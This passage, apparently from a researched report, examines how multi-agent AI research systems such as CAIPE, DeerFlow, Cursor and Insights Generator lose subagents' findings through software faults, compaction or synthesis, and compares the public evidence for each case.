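According to CNOE's *Spec*, a companion document from the project that publishes CAIPE, the repair replaced the marker with a counter. Once more than one subagent had finished, the software gave the supervisor's synthesis priority over any single agent's text. Structured data from a subagent, such as a form, still came first, which could in principle hide the other agents' findings again. CNOE marked the code and documentation as complete but not the validation tests, and it has since abandoned the approach. Aradhyula gives a test request and the expected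 result but does not report the actual result.

In this case, the supervisor may have written a perfect synthesis that the software then discarded. The findings still count as dropped, but they were lost after the combining step, so a better language model would not have prevented the loss.

A software fault that drops reports can look like bias against minority findings, as can chance and position. If the software keeps only one of three reports, it may lose a finding that appears in just one of them, but never a finding that appears in all three.

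If software drops a finding that the lead agent included in its output, an investigator who compared only the agent's input with the final answer would blame the model. To distinguish a software fault from an omission by the model, a trace also has to record the lead agent's output before the software processes it.

### Reports that never reach the lead agent

In two other public cases, reports were lost before the lead agent could combine them. The first comes from DeerFlow, a ByteDance system whose lead agent can send subagents to do research. deer-flow's *Subagent task completes internally but parent task result fails* (2026), an issue opened in May, includes extracts from the logs. The subagents completed their tasks, but the step that recorded their token use then crashed, and the software treated this as a failure of the whole task. The lead agent received an error message instead of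 the report, with instructions to continue with what it had or choose another tool.

In several runs, the lead agent then did the research itself, repeating some of the subagents' work. It had at least detected that something was wrong, but its own search might have missed a fact that a subagent had found. The issue does not include the lost reports, so nobody outside the project can check whether this happened.

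The second case involves Cursor, a code editor. In *Reports Not Reaching the Main Agent*, a forum thread from July 2026, a user complained that subagents' reports repeatedly failed to arrive. A support reply said that Cursor had reproduced the problem. A subagent would write its detailed findings and then a short closing message, and the main agent sometimes received only the closing message. The main agent often had to run the subagent again to get the details. The user could still see the full report on screen, even when the main agent had not received it.

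This kind of loss can happen wherever software passes on only a subagent's last message. The framework code quoted in *Preventing sub agents structured output post processing in a deep agent*, a LangChain forum thread, works this way and leaves out the subagent's separate structured response. If a subagent recorded the March lapse in that response and ended with "Register check complete", the main agent would receive only the closing message. Cursor advises making subagents put their complete findings in the final message.

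A lead agent can also lose a report after receiving it. According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, a coding agent, the software replaces the history of a long conversation with a much shorter summary, a process called compaction. GitHub warns that this inevitably loses some detail, including the full output of commands. If a lead agent's software did the same between two rounds of research, an early report could be gone by the time the agent wrote its answer. An auditor who checked only that the report had been delivered would wrongly blame the final synthesis for the loss.

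### What other builders changed

LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, describes its research system in *Open Deep Research* (2025). In earlier versions, subagents wrote sections of the final report in parallel, and the reports were disjointed because the subagents were poorly coordinated. In the newer design, subagents only do research. Each writes a detailed, cited answer to its own part of the question and removes irrelevant material. When the supervisor decides that the research is sufficient, a single model call writes the whole report from the research brief and all the subagents' findings.

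The new design makes it easier to notice that two subagents disagree, since one model reads both findings, but that model can also leave one of them out. When each subagent wrote its own section, the one that had read the register could have reported the lapse directly, even if another section contradicted it. LangChain reports that the change fixed the disjointed writing, but does not say whether more or fewer findings went missing.

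Mehta, in *Lessons from Building a Deep Research System*, describes a system that eventually stopped using subagents for searches. Its first version had a separate planner, which received only a structured record of the research so far. When a user who had read a report on a company's market position asked to focus only on pricing risks in Southeast Asia, the planner frequently broadened the research again. The orchestrator had interpreted the request correctly from the conversation, but the planner did not receive that interpretation. The team moved planning into the orchestrator.

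The next version assigned a subagent to every search query. Mehta says this made the system slow and expensive, so the team replaced the subagents with fixed procedures that rank sources, extract evidence and return the results. Mehta does not mention lost findings. The new procedures can lose findings too, because the orchestrator never sees the material they discard.

The team later made a change more relevant to minority findings. It told the model that writes the report to weigh the strength of evidence instead of treating every supported claim alike, because the researchers who tried the system cared about how strong the evidence was, while the developers had mainly asked whether a claim had any support. With that instruction, a model might give one official register more weight than three weaker sources. Mehta reports better scores from a model judge for relevance, evidence strength,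 trust in citations and source diversity, but these scores do not measure whether a contrary finding reached the report.

### An instruction to keep small findings

Some developers tell the lead agent not to discard rare findings. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in large collections of agent transcripts. Its Scout subagents read a sample and propose hypotheses, and its Investigator subagents each test one hypothesis against the full collection. The orchestrator's prompt states that findings about small groups of transcripts are often valuable and includes the instruction "do not drop a hypothesis because its cohort is small."

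The instruction suggests that the developers had seen this happen or expected it to. It does not show how often an orchestrator without the instruction would drop such a hypothesis. A pattern is rare here if few transcripts contain it, so it is not necessarily a minority finding, because every Scout may still report it.

Other rules in the system make small findings less likely to be reported. Investigators must not generalize from fewer than 20 transcripts in a comparison, and they must label such evidence as low confidence. Only hypotheses that an Investigator confirms enter the final report. A real but rare pattern might therefore be tested, found inconclusive and left out. This is a reasonable precaution against false patterns, and an inconclusive test is a better reason for the orchestrator to leave something out than the size of the group alone.

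Insights Generator's subagents also save the full evidence for each hypothesis in a separate file that the orchestrator can open, and return short summaries to it. In comparisons by a model judge on two benchmarks, Insights Generator's reports had an average win rate of 76.0%, against 60.7% for a system with similar subagents but no shared data store. The comparisons tested whole systems, so they do not show how much the files or the instruction about small groups contributed.

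### What outsiders can check

A complete transcript would let an outsider confirm that a subagent had reported a correct finding and see where it disappeared. None of the cases from deployed systems comes with one:

| Case | Where the information disappeared | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about Anthropic's Research system | Causes not broken down; those considered were upstream | A short description, no transcript |
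| CAIPE | After synthesis, in the software that assembled the final answer | The faulty code and a test request, no transcript |
| DeerFlow | Between the subagents and the lead agent | Extracts from the logs, no full transcript |
| Cursor | Between the subagent and the main agent | A reply confirming the fault, no transcript |

DeerFlow has the strongest evidence, because the extracts show both that the subagents finished and the error that the lead agent received. CAIPE's code shows how the synthesis could disappear, but the written account contradicts itself. For Cursor, outsiders have to rely on the reply. This list excludes the flights missing from Hoang's table because the rebuilt version lost them, and users never saw that version's answers.

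None of these four is a confirmed case of a lead agent reading a correct finding and leaving it out. The builders also do not publish how often their systems drop findings in production, so readers cannot tell from the public accounts whether the problem is common or rare.

Bug reports probably overstate the share of lost findings caused by software faults. A software fault often produces an error message or a visibly incomplete answer, and developers can reproduce it. When a model leaves out a contrary finding, the answer looks finished, so the user has no reason to open an issue.
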